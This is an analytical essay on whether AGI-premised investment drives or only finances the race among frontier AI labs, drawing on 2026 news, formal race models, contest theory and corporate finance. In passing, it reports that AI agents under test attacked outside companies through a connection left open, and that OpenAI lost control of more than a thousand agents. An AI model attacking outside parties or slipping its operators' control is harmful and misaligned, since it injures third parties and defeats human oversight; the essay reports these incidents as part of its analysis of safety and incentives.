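# Does AGI-Premised Investment Cause AI Racing or Only Finance It?

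## The question, its terms and the three answers given

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, although companies and investors define it differently. Frontier labs are companies that train AI models among the most capable yet built. The best known are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind. Investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI companies, partly because they hope one will build AGI.

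On one weekend in September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI all agreed that AI development needed to slow down, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Investors' money is an obvious possible reason why the labs don't slow down. It may make them race, or it may only pay for a race that founders' ambition and rivalry between states would produce anyway.

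The answer matters for policy because pressure on investors should slow the race if they drive it, but would mostly change who pays if they only finance it. A 2024 post from a training programme for AI safety researchers, *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important*, calls the investors' role "unclear" and lists questions that depend on it, including whether labs would behave differently if investors understood the dangers and whether rules that alter the labs' financial incentives would alter their conduct.

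### What the money buys

A lab buys or rents very large numbers of specialised chips, housed in data centres that supply electricity and cooling. It uses them for weeks or months to train a model, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts and responds well across a huge body of data. Researchers design the training run and test ideas on smaller ones first. Once the model is on sale, the lab uses more chips to answer customers' requests. More computing power has so far tended to produce more capable models, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that developers are betting computing power will continue to matter. The figures in Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* imply that computing and infrastructure made up about half of Anthropic's operating costs in the first half of 2026.

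Labs must pay much of this bill before the revenue arrives. OpenAI is on course to spend $45 billion more cash in 2026 than its business brings in, according to unnamed people cited in The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the middle of 2026 and still held 80% of it in cash, Mint reports, but it went to the stock market for more. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi uses the company's prospectus to count commitments to buy computing worth roughly six times its cash and short-term investments. Anthropic made a small operating profit in the second quarter, and a lab could in principle fund its growth from its own revenue, but it would then build later and on a smaller scale. Outside capital lets a start-up spend the income of future years now, while a lab inside a large technology company can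 draw on its parent's profits.

An investment is AGI-premised, whatever the buyer believes, if its price makes sense only when the company has some chance of building AGI and keeping much of the value. Anthropic's prospectus illustrates the reasoning that can support such a price. Mint reports that it effectively puts the company's potential market at $40 trillion, Anthropic's estimate of the value of the work that knowledge workers did worldwide in 2025. A firm that sold tools to those workers would instead count what their employers spend on tools. Such estimates are partly salesmanship, and they don't show how much of a lab's valuation is AGI premium, the part that expected revenue from ordinary AI products cannot explain.

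### Racing and corner-cutting

A lab is racing when it develops faster than it would choose to if its rivals were certain to slow down too. Speed alone doesn't prove that a lab is racing. A lab's revenue can multiply within a year because customers like the product, and two labs can compete hard on price and quality while each moves at the pace it prefers. Reacting to a rival doesn't prove it either. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on a famous unsolved mathematics problem after its staff saw rumours that Anthropic had already solved it, but OpenAI might have been happy to run the experiment that month anyway.

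A lab is visibly racing when it says it would prefer to go slower but keeps its speed until others slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) comes close to describing his own company this way. He writes that AI companies must slow the improvement of their models, but the one step he commits Anthropic to taking alone is giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. He leaves limits on the rate of progress to coordination among companies. thezvi finds the same condition in the prospectus. In November, Amodei went somewhat further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), announcing voluntary first steps towards a framework that includes speed limits.

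Such statements are weak evidence on their own. A lab gives up little by offering to slow down if everyone else does, and the leader gives up least, since a general slowdown would preserve its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning when Amodei made his proposal. It would be more informative to see whether a lab slows down once its rivals have verifiably done so, or brings a release forward when a competitor announces one.

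Corner-cutting means spending less time, computing power or staff on safety than the lab itself thinks right, in order to move faster. Because the standard is the lab's own judgement, people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still use the term. Observers can compare a lab's conduct with its safety framework, a document that sets out how it will manage risks as its models improve. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. A lab cuts a corner if it shortens a test its framework calls for because a launch date is near. This comparison is limited, because most of these frameworks are voluntary and a lab in a hurry can rewrite its standard instead of breaking it. A mistake is not necessarily corner-cutting. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic and a testing partner accidentally left an internet connection open to AI agents under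 test, and that the agents attacked outside companies. Calling that corner-cutting would require evidence that somebody knew a better check was due and skipped it for speed.

### Three answers

On the driver view, abundant capital makes the race faster, larger or less safe than it would otherwise be. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said he believes the head of every main AI company "wants to disarm" but cannot do so alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would throw out its chief executive (Fortune, 2026). Some of them had said so in public and others had told him in private, he added, according to NDTV. Karpf writes that the companies race "to win market share and attract investor cash", which makes investment a goal of the race as well as a source of funds for it. Together, these claims describe a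 loop in which companies spend money on computing power, use it to gain a lead, and then use the lead to raise a larger round of funding at a valuation that only further speed can justify.

Russell's argument conflates the fear of being overtaken with the threat of dismissal. The fear would remain even if every investor were patient, so only the threat comes from investors. That threat varies from lab to lab. According to thezvi, Anthropic's founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so outside shareholders cannot outvote them on those matters. Outside shareholders can still decline to buy the next issue of shares, and commenters on *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important* thought this informal power was more important than formal power. Russell's evidence is also hearsay from people who have a reason to describe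 themselves as trapped.

The financing view holds that ambition and rivalry drive the race and capital follows them, so the race would continue with other funding if investors held back. The Soviet Union built nuclear and biological weapons without shareholders. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* quotes Donald Trump as saying in September 2026, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that nothing else would matter if China led. A government that believes this has reason to pay for AI itself if private funding runs out. Founders also have their own motives. One commenter on the 2024 post concluded from the 2023 struggle over control of OpenAI that talent and "the raw fascination with creating a god" might outweigh capital.

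Amodei comes closest to this view among people inside the labs, though he holds only part of it. He argues in his September essay that not building the technology deprives people of its benefits or puts it in the hands of authoritarian powers. In his November essay, he calls a pause infeasible and writes that a sizable number of actors are able to build powerful AI. This position suits a company that raises vast sums, since taking the money does little harm if the race would happen anyway. Yet Amodei also blames commercial incentives for a race to the bottom, and he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If a leading lab makes the others move faster, then whatever put it in the lead, including investors' money, has helped accelerate the field.

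The cushion view contradicts the driver view on safety. It holds that a well-funded lab can delay, while a lab short of cash has to ship a product or impress a backer by a certain date. Altman relied on this reasoning when he explained why OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026. He told Fortune that a listing would be "ill-advised" given everything happening with safety, and that "we don't feel pressure on that" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He also wanted the company to be able to make decisions against its shareholders' evident interest. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, had told staff in August that the money raised in March "gives us flexibility" (Financial Express, 2026, *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027*). According to figures in cash.ch's *Presse* (2026), OpenAI's liquid funds at the end of September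 would last more than two years at its projected 2027 rate of spending.

Both executives were talking about the date of a share sale, and neither claimed that the money had allowed a longer safety test. There were also other reasons to wait. Ma recalls that in June, when OpenAI was already leaning towards delay, a top consideration was how poorly SpaceX's shares had performed after listing. The cushion also didn't prevent OpenAI from losing control of more than a thousand agents in July, four months after its record funding round. The cushion view could still be right, because it requires only that a poorer lab would have done worse.

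### What "cause" means here

Each of these views implies a claim about what would have happened if capital had been scarcer or investors had demanded a higher return. Three things might have changed. The first is how fast each lab develops AI, measured by the computing power in its training runs or the months between its models. The second is how many labs compete at the frontier. The third is the share of effort that goes to safety, measured in staff, computing power and testing time.

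The three views disagree about what would happen if all investors left all start-ups. If only one investor walks away from Anthropic, another may buy the shares at nearly the same price and nothing changes, but this does not show that nothing would change if every investor left.

Capital can permit a race or intensify it. A start-up cannot train a frontier model without enough money, but once it has enough, more money does not change whether it can enter the race. If capital also intensifies the race, each further billion makes the lab faster or more careless. Capital could well do both, permitting the race by letting start-ups enter and intensifying it by paying for bigger training runs and attaching expectations to them. Showing that OpenAI could not have existed without investors establishes that capital permitted the race, but not whether it intensified it.

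Anthropic's accounts show how hard the test is to apply. By June 2026 the company had used up less than a tenth of the money it had raised, which suggests that it could have moved just as fast with much less. But the unused billions may be what makes its long cloud contracts possible, because a cloud company that signs for seven to ten years wants to know that its customer can pay.

### Why comparing rich and poor labs does not settle it

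Investors look for ambitious founders, strong researchers and models that improve quickly, so the best-funded labs would be among the fastest even if money had no effect on speed. This is reverse causation, and the order of events is a poor guide to it, because a lab draws up its plans, raises money to carry them out and then trains the model. The money comes before the speed in every such case, whether it caused the lab's ambition or was raised because of it.

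Belief in AGI creates a second difficulty because it can cause both racing and investment. People who think AGI is near will found labs, work faster and invest. In June 2026 Anthropic filed confidential papers for its share sale and, three days later, announced that it was on a path towards AI that improves itself. Less than a week after that, OpenAI published its aim of building an automated AI researcher and disclosed its own filing on the same day, according to Hindustan Times. The coming share sales may have pushed both companies towards bolder goals. But rapid progress in the models could just as easily have persuaded managers to aim higher and bankers to sell, without either decision influencing the other.

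Evidence that avoids both problems has to come from cases where the supply of funding changed for reasons unrelated to a lab's prospects, where labs or governments pursued AI without such investors, or where an experimenter assigned the money.

The views do not exclude one another. If deep funding made a lab faster and also let it spend a larger share on safety, the driver view would be right on the first margin and the cushion view on the third. The table lists what each view predicts if capital for AI start-ups becomes scarcer.

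| View | Speed of each lab | Number of labs | Share of effort on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Falls clearly | Falls | Rises, as pressure from rivals and investors eases |
| Financing | Falls little, or only until other funds arrive | Fewer start-ups, but large companies and states fill the gap | Stays about the same |
| Cushion | No firm prediction; labs short of cash may rush releases | Falls, and some survivors come close to failure | Falls, as labs can no longer afford delay |

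## What race models say about bigger prizes, more rivals and more money

Formal work on AI races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016), which showed how the value of finishing first can lead developers to sacrifice safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) has a similar model. Each firm has a capability, the speed at which its talent, money and other resources would let it develop transformative AI without precautions. Precautions slow a firm down, and the firm that is fastest after taking them wins. A disaster may follow if the winner was careless. A firm can improve its chances of winning by cutting safety, but that encourages its competitors to do the same. The model also includes "enmity", which measures how bad a firm thinks a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster. Investors have no obvious influence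 on enmity, which is closer to the ambition and rivalry that the financing view stresses.

Capital could make winning such a race worth more, allow more firms to compete, or give each firm more resources. These changes don't all have the same effect on speed and safety, so whether more capital makes a race worse depends on which of them it causes.

### A bigger prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) explicitly models the size of the prize. The model begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A higher share brings the end date forward. In the main version of the model, it also raises the risk of a catastrophe that wipes out the value of every lab, because safety researchers have had less time to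 learn. If no catastrophe happens, each lab has a base value, B, and one also wins a prize, Π. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it.

Suppose one of N equal labs considers finishing a month later. Its gains would arrive a month later, which would reduce its expected value by a fraction r, the monthly discount rate. Its chance of winning the prize would also fall, which would reduce its expected value by a further fraction κ(N − 1)π/N. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, so κ measures how much a head start matters. The prize's share of the industry's final value is π = Π/(Π + NB), which is also the share of each lab's expected value that depends on winning.

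The benefit of waiting is a lower hazard, meaning a lower monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. Gan calls the reduction from one more month of delay the value of a month, V. But each lab's models carry only one Nth of the industry's hazard, so a lab that waits alone removes only V/N. It accepts the delay if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives the hurdle that one more month of delay must clear:

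V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan sets r at 0.25% a month, κ at 7.5% and the prize at three times each lab's base value. With this κ, a lab one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of the prize, against one third if all three are level. With three labs, a month's delay lowers a lab's expected value by 0.25% through discounting and 2.5% through worse odds. Tripling the sum gives a hurdle of about 8.3% a month. A common rule would delay all the labs equally, so their odds wouldn't change, and they would count the whole hazard. They would then accept a month's delay for a hazard reduction of only 0.25%.

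If the prize shrinks to one times base value, π falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the hurdle falls to 4.5% by simple arithmetic. In Gan's calculations, the labs then cut research from 50% of their computing power to 8.4%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 48.7%. This is a formal version of the driver view, in which labs become less willing to wait if investors make winning more valuable.

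The hurdle depends on the size of the prize relative to the base value. A boom that doubled both the value of every surviving lab and the winner's extra reward would leave the hurdle unchanged, so it would not speed up the race through this channel. Doubling only the base value would lower the hurdle from 8.3% to about 5.8%, because each lab would have more to lose in a catastrophe and less of its value would depend on coming first. A lab's valuation can therefore include an AGI premium that doesn't reflect a bigger prize. Investors who expect AGI to enrich several labs equally are paying for a higher base value, even though their investment is AGI-premised.

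Investors also have influence through the discount rate. Gan assumes a rate of 3% a year. If investors demanded 12% and labs discounted their gains accordingly, the hurdle for three labs would rise to 10.5%. More expensive capital would make these labs hurry, because delay would reduce the present value of their gains by more. In practice, the higher rate would also leave them with fewer chips, but Gan's model omits that effect by assuming that computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do.

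Gan also asks how much of the danger comes from the contest for the prize. A common rule would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 6%, a gap of 69 percentage points. The gap arises because labs compete for the prize and because each lab counts only its own share of the hazard. Removing the contest first, by making the prize a lottery that ignores arrival dates, lowers the probability to 12% and closes 91% of the gap. If each lab first counts all the hazard that its own research adds, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the original gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes about 65% of the gap.

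The order in which the two forces are removed matters because they multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the hazard behaves as if every private gain from speed were three times as large, including the gain from better odds of winning. Removing either force therefore slows the labs a lot, and the one removed first explains most of the gap. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest explains 69% of the gap when it is removed first and 20% when it is removed second, or 44% on average.

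If the risk is lower still, below about 11.8%, discounting and the uncounted hazard are enough to make labs race past the speed that Gan assumes, even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the probability of catastrophe between 5% and 10%, though he points out that the risk during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates. Founders who think the danger is small would hurry even if investors offered nothing extra for winning, so their haste would be weak evidence that the prize drives them.

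These percentages depend on assumed parameters and are not estimates of the real industry. Gan set the racing speed by assuming that labs put half their computing power into research, then chose κ so that labs in the model would pick that speed. The contest therefore accounts for whatever part of the speed discounting and shared hazard do not explain. The 75% risk and the 18-month period come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calls the parameters illustrative. The model also contains no investors, so anyone using it as evidence about capital has to assume that investors affect the prize, and by how much.

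### More rivals

Capital can also add labs to the race. With the prize at three times base value, Gan's hurdle is 5.0% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. The hurdle rises because each new lab lowers the fraction of the total hazard that any one lab takes into account, and gives the others one more rival to take the prize from. The prize becomes a smaller part of the industry's value as labs join, but this offsets only some of the increase.

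The table compares a change in the number of labs with a change in the prize. The hurdles for prizes of one and nine times base value are calculated from Gan's formula, and the other results are Gan's own.

| Labs | Prize as a multiple of base value | Hurdle, % a month | Computing power spent on research | Length of the period, months | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.0 | 11% | 28 | 53% |
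| 3 | 1 | 4.5 | 8% | 29 | 49% |
| 3 | 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 3 | 9 | 12.0 | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| 4 | 3 | 10.6 | 95% | 15 | 81% |

Going from three labs to two has about the same effect as cutting the prize by two thirds. So outside capital may matter greatly if it keeps a third lab in the race, even if it never changes how the other two behave towards their own investors. It loses that influence if a large company or a state would step in instead, as the financing view predicts.

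The hurdles in the table use Gan's assumption that a fixed total hazard is spread over the labs, so a fourth lab adds danger only if research speeds up. If every new lab brings its own hazard, the hurdle peaks at three labs and falls to about 8.0% at four, because the labs' combined base value grows while the prize stays the same size. Each lab may then do slightly less research, but in Gan's calculations for one to five labs, the total risk still rises with every lab added.

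In Gan's model, additional labs bring their own computing power, much as they would in a funding boom. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models firms that divide a fixed pool of resources. Each firm can spend on speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, or on safety, which lowers the risk of disaster. As the number of firms grows, more of the pool goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. In both models, more rivals mean more danger, whether they bring new resources or divide existing ones.

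Investors who persuaded one lab to slow down would reduce the risk of catastrophe much less than a rule that slowed every lab. In Gan's model with three labs, when one almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs only from 50% of computing power to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this reduction is 27% of what a rule holding all three labs to the same speed would achieve. If one lab slows down only slightly, its rivals slow down a little when the prize is more than three times its base value and speed up a little when it is less. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda teach, describes their model more hopefully, saying that competitors respond to a credible commitment to caution by slowing down too.

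### More money for each lab

The third possibility is that every lab becomes richer while the prize and the number of rivals stay the same. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. Whether they raise or lower the risk of doom, given that somebody builds AGI, depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical value. Below it, achieving AGI has a positive expected payoff for the firms, while above it they race even though the expected payoff is negative.

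When there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because, as UChicago Harris explains, developers can then put more into safety alongside capability. The effect changes sign as the number of firms grows, so extra resources must make disaster more likely when there are many. Dziuda explains that firms would stay in such a race because their rivals are racing anyway and a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. She suggests first limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

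This result comes closest to a formal basis for the cushion view, but it supports only part of it. In this model, a well-funded lab reaches AGI sooner, and may do so more safely, but it doesn't use its money to delay. Altman's argument about OpenAI's funds concerns delay, so it would need a different model.

The result also shows why the number of labs and the money per lab should be considered separately. If a boom enriches the existing labs and also brings in new ones, the extra money per lab might lower the risk at first. But the entrants could push the industry over the critical number, after which the same money would raise the risk. In a funding crash, the surviving labs could gain from having fewer rivals even as they lost resources.

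It is hard to tell whether today's industry is above or below the critical number. If Stuart Russell is right that the heads of the main AI companies want to "disarm" but can't do so alone, some labs may be racing despite a negative expected payoff, as firms do above that number. Amodei's claim that not building the technology would deprive people of its benefits fits an industry below it better. But neither man was describing a company's expected payoff, and a chief executive can think that AI is bad for the world but good for the firm, or the reverse.

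Money also helps only to the extent that labs can buy safety. They can buy more researchers, computing power for tests and outside evaluation. But some safety knowledge may come only with time, as people gain experience with each generation of models, and a faster lab leaves less of that time. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* is more optimistic. When firms' capabilities are higher, a given level of safety is likely to reduce their score by a smaller proportion, so a general increase in resources could make caution less of a disadvantage.

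Gan's model falls somewhere in between. Half of the normal rate of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half has diminishing returns, so a lab that quadruples its computing power for safety learns only 1.5 times as fast. In the model, labs also offset part of any safety gain by going faster. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, racing labs would raise research from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 53.6%. Under a common rule with the same share for safety, it would be 4.1%. A rich lab that funds safety generously may therefore still be racing, because it uses some of the added safety to speed up, even if it isn't cutting corners by its own standard.

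### Waiting together and going early

Two firms in a race don't necessarily end up at full speed. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their pace at any moment, from a complete pause to maximum speed. A safety threshold, which stands for things like alignment research and institutional preparedness, rises at a steady rate that the firms can't change. A disaster can occur only while the more advanced firm's capability is above the threshold, and it would end both firms' profits for good. Each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does.

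When the hazard is low, a race is the only stable outcome of the kinds examined. When it is intermediate, the firms may either race or pace themselves, and each choice makes sense if the other firm makes it too. When it is high, only pacing is stable. Firms that are level and pacing advance at the same rate as safety. If one falls behind, it advances at full speed to catch up, while the leader stops at a chosen distance above the threshold and waits.

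Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 4% a year if they raced, and by 2% a year if they paced themselves, advancing only as fast as safety did. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, both firms do better by pacing together once racing carries the equivalent of a constant disaster hazard above 2% a year. Profit-maximising firms can therefore have a selfish reason to slow down, even if no government makes them and they don't care about anyone else's losses. Pacing isn't necessarily stable, though, because each firm must also resist the chance to pull ahead while the other holds back.

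Pacing is also easier to sustain when investors are more patient (a lower discount rate), when safety work progresses faster and when the hazard is higher. The effect of patience fits the cushion view if deep funding comes from patient investors, and the driver view if it comes from people who want quick returns. But the model may understate how hard it is for a start-up to wait, because it assumes that a firm that pauses keeps earning profits from its existing AI systems and that development has no direct cost. If a lab relies on the next round of funding, its investors could stop funding it once its progress stops.

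Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a lab that hides its best models until release can break an understanding and build a larger lead before its rival notices. Fundraising could help rivals detect a breach, since a lab has reason to show investors its progress, but it may do so in private.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker result. Tan starts from real options theory, which treats the chance to invest later as valuable. A firm that can't reverse an investment and doesn't know how it will turn out usually gains by waiting to learn more. The more uncertain the outcome, the more waiting is worth, but a rival can destroy this value by moving first. In ordinary technology races, firms weigh the value of waiting against the risk that a rival moves first, and with enough uncertainty both may still wait. Tan argues that a catastrophe that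 would ruin both firms removes this reason to wait.

A simpler example than Tan's continuous-time game illustrates the idea. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and, whichever firm deploys AGI, there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that costs each firm 2,000. A firm that deploys first has a 90% chance of the prize, worth 90, and an expected loss of 200, so its expected payoff is −110. If it waits and its rival is certain to deploy, it gets no prize and faces the same expected loss, so its expected payoff is −200. Deploying is better by 90. Because the expected loss is the same either way, making the catastrophe ten times as costly would not change the decision.

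Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which firms deploy despite a negative expected value. The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. In the example, the first mover has an expected gain of 40 if the damage from a catastrophe is 500 and an expected loss if it is 2,000, but it deploys in both cases.

The result depends on the rival going ahead whatever the firm does. If there were a 50% chance that the rival would also hold back for good, the firm's expected loss from waiting would be 100 instead of 200, and it would prefer to wait. The size of the catastrophe would then affect its decision again. Fudenberg and Koh get a different answer largely because a firm's pause in their model can lead its rival to pause too, so a higher hazard encourages restraint. Tan makes a similar comparison with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which cooperation is stable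 if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. That model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas Tan's firms are already racing.

Tan also assumes that the second firm ends up with almost nothing, so nearly everything a firm has to gain comes from winning. This is why one of Tan's two remedies is sharing the prize. The other is making a firm liable for the harm it causes, which limited liability would weaken. If investors expect several labs to prosper, or hold shares in more than one, the assumption of a single winner is doubtful for the money at stake. It may still describe what governments think they are fighting over.

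### From an investor's valuation to a founder's prize

These models show what labs would do given certain payoffs, but none shows that investors cause labs to race. Each treats a lab as a single decision-maker that knows what it wants, but a real lab's founders, staff, directors and shareholders may want different things. The models also can't show whether people behave as the equilibria predict.

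The argument that capital speeds up labs by raising the prize assumes that investors will value the winner much more highly than the other survivors. Today's valuations don't show whether they will. Suppose three equal labs are worth 2 units each, ignoring discounting and the risk of catastrophe. Each might have a base value of 1 and a one-in-three chance at a prize of 3, or a base value of 2 and no prize to win. With Gan's other numbers, the hurdle is 8.3% a month in the first case and 0.75% in the second. It would help to know how the prices of a lab and its rivals move when that lab gains or loses the lead.

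One also has to assume that founders see the prize as investors do. A founder with a large stake gains when the valuation rises, and may also want a higher valuation because it makes the next funding round easier. But a founder may care far more about making history, keeping AGI out of the wrong hands or proving a rival wrong. That founder would see a huge prize even if no investor would pay for it, and a fall in valuations would do little to slow them down. The formula combines all these motives in one symbol, Π. The driver view is right only if a good part of Π comes from investors, and the financing view only if most of it existed before they invested.

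## What finance theory says about spending limits and firms close to failure

Race models mostly treat money as one resource among several. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, for instance, find that richer labs can be safer or more dangerous depending on how many of them compete. Economists have studied money more directly in two other settings. In research on contests, they ask whether total spending rises when contestants have no spending limit, which bears on the driver view. In corporate finance, they ask whether owners take more risks when their firm is short of money, which bears on the cushion view. Most of this research predates the AI boom, so its assumptions may not fit frontier labs.

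### Lifting a limit on spending

In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays its own bid but only the highest bidder wins. A race to build AI is somewhat similar, because a lab can't recover the cost of a training run when a rival's model turns out better. In *Caps on Political Lobbying*, Che and Gale (1998) used such an auction to model two lobbyists competing for a government favour, and showed that a legal cap on what each may spend can raise their total spending. They note that the result also applies to contestants with limited funds, and that limiting each firm's research spending could raise the total and bring innovation sooner. Scarce capital is a cap of this kind, and a funding boom lifts it.

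Suppose two labs each value winning at 100, the lab that spends more wins, and neither can spend more than 19. Both spend the full 19, because a lab that spent less would certainly lose. Each then has an even chance of winning, so its expected gain is 50 minus 19, or 31. Total spending is 38. Without the cap, a lab that always spent the same amount would lose to a rival that spent slightly more, so each lab has to be unpredictable. In equilibrium, each spends a random amount between 0 and 100, averaging 50. Their expected total spending is then 100, the full value of the prize, so each lab's expected gain is zero, compared with 31 under the cap.

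Now suppose that one lab values winning at 100 and the other at only 40. With a cap of 19, both still spend 19, because an even chance of winning is worth 20 to the weaker lab. Without the cap, the weaker lab would never spend more than 40, and the stronger lab could always outbid it. The weaker lab therefore stays out 60% of the time and spends 8 on average, while the stronger lab needs to spend only 20 on average to win 80% of the time. Lifting the cap reduces total spending from 38 to 28.

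In Che and Gale's model, expected total spending without a cap is v₂(v₁ + v₂)/2v₁, where v₁ is the higher of the two values and v₂ the lower. A cap of m makes the total 2m if m is below half of v₂, and a looser cap leaves the total unchanged. In the uneven example, a cap therefore raises total spending only if it lies between 14 and 20. A cap of 10 would hold the total to 20, so lifting it would increase spending. Abundant money raises total spending in an even contest whenever the old cap was tight enough to matter, but lowers it in an uneven contest only if the old cap was in the range that raises spending.

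A spending cap can also attract more contestants. Suppose three labs value the prize at 100, 60 and 58. Without a cap, only the first two spend anything, and their expected total spending is 48. With a cap of 19, Che and Gale's result for larger contests implies that all three spend 19, for a total of 57. The third lab joins because the leaders can no longer outspend it. This contradicts the usual expectation that scarce capital reduces the number of labs. The result requires a cap high enough for a lab to compete at all, which may not be true of a severe funding drought.

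The size of the prize and the supply of money also reinforce each other. If both labs in the even contest came to value winning at 200, they would still spend 38 together under a cap of 19 each, but without the cap their combined expected spending would double from 100 to 200. A growing belief in AGI could therefore have little effect on spending until investors supplied the funds. In this model, capital allows a bigger race even when the desire to win comes from somewhere else, which combines the driver and financing views.

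### When the limit is a higher price

Scarce capital rarely sets an absolute ceiling on spending, because a lab can usually raise more by selling shares at a lower price or borrowing at a higher rate. Kaplan and Wettstein's 2006 comment on the original paper, *Caps on Political Lobbying*, lets contestants exceed the cap at an extra cost that is the same for both. Their total outlay, including the extra cost, doesn't change, but their bids fall. If expensive capital doubled the full cost of every unit of computing, the labs with values of 100 and 40 would still spend 28 in expectation but get only half as much computing. Cheaper capital would then increase computing in both even and uneven contests, and would lose its calming effect.

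Che and Gale's reply, also titled *Caps on Political Lobbying* (2006), shows that when rivals have different costs, a soft cap can still raise their combined costs if it hurts the stronger contestant more. This could happen, for example, because the stronger contestant is better at raising money and relies on it more. The weaker one then has a better chance of winning and competes harder. By the same logic, a squeeze on outside capital could intensify the race if a start-up were ahead of Google, since it would narrow the gap. If Google were ahead, the squeeze would widen the gap and might make the race less intense.

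In the reply, contestants can also replace money with effort. A lab that couldn't afford more chips might rely on longer hours or better ideas, but it might also skip safety tests to save time. Che and Gale don't consider safety, but if skipping tests can make up for a shortage of chips, scarce capital could both reduce spending and increase corner-cutting. That would support the cushion view even where the driver view was right about speed.

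The finding that a cap can raise spending is fairly sensitive to assumptions. *Bid Caps in Contests* (Olszewski and Siegel, 2016) shows that a cap always reduces total spending in a large contest if costs rise in proportion to bids. Everyone in a large contest faces nearly the same competition, so small changes in the cap have small effects. Two unequal rivals each face a different opponent, and a slightly lower cap can suddenly bring a discouraged rival back into the contest. *Politician preferences and caps on political lobbying* (2006) finds that tightening a cap that already binds always reduces expected spending if the politician awarding the prize prefers one side. A lab with loyal customers or a friendly government may have a similar advantage.

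The effect also depends on knowing which contest is coming. *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying* finds that a lower cap may raise actual spending but always reduces the spending expected beforehand. As a rough illustration, someone who thought the even and uneven contests in the two-lab examples were equally likely would expect total spending of 64 without a cap and 38 with a cap of 19. Unless we have good reason to think the frontier labs are badly mismatched, contest theory therefore supports the view that more capital means more spending.

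Frontier labs fit parts of this theory well. There are few of them, so results for two or three contestants are relevant, and much of their spending can't be recovered. But a lab that comes second still has a product to sell and can use its chips to serve customers, so it doesn't lose everything it spent. A lab with better ideas may also beat one that spends more. And labs raise and spend money over years, adjusting as they learn about each other, rather than bidding once in secret. These differences probably make labs less sensitive to capital than bidders in an all-pay auction. Total spending is also only one part of a race, and by itself it is weak evidence of how carefully each lab works.

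### Owners with little to lose

Under limited liability, a company's owners can lose only what they have invested, and its lenders bear any remaining loss if it fails. Jensen and Meckling (1976) give the example of an entrepreneur who has put $10,000 into a firm and wants to borrow $100 million. The entrepreneur would be tempted to bet the money on long shots, keeping most of the gain if a bet succeeded and leaving the lenders with most of the loss if it failed.

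They also describe shares in an indebted company as a call option, a right to buy something at a fixed price. The owners can buy the company from its lenders by repaying the debt, and will do so only if the company is worth more than it owes. An option becomes more valuable as the possible outcomes spread out, because its holder benefits from the best ones and can walk away from the worst. Owners may therefore promise lenders a safe project and then switch to a risky one, even if the switch makes the company less valuable overall. Economists call this risk-shifting, or gambling for resurrection when the firm is so weak that only a gamble could leave its owners with anything.

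Suppose a lab owes 100 and has no cash. A careful release of its next model would bring in 90 for certain. A rushed release would bring in 200 with a probability of 0.3 and otherwise nothing, so its expected value is 60. If the lab releases carefully, the lenders get all 90 and the owners get nothing. The owners therefore choose to rush, because that gives them a 30% chance of keeping 100 after repaying the debt, an expected gain of 30.

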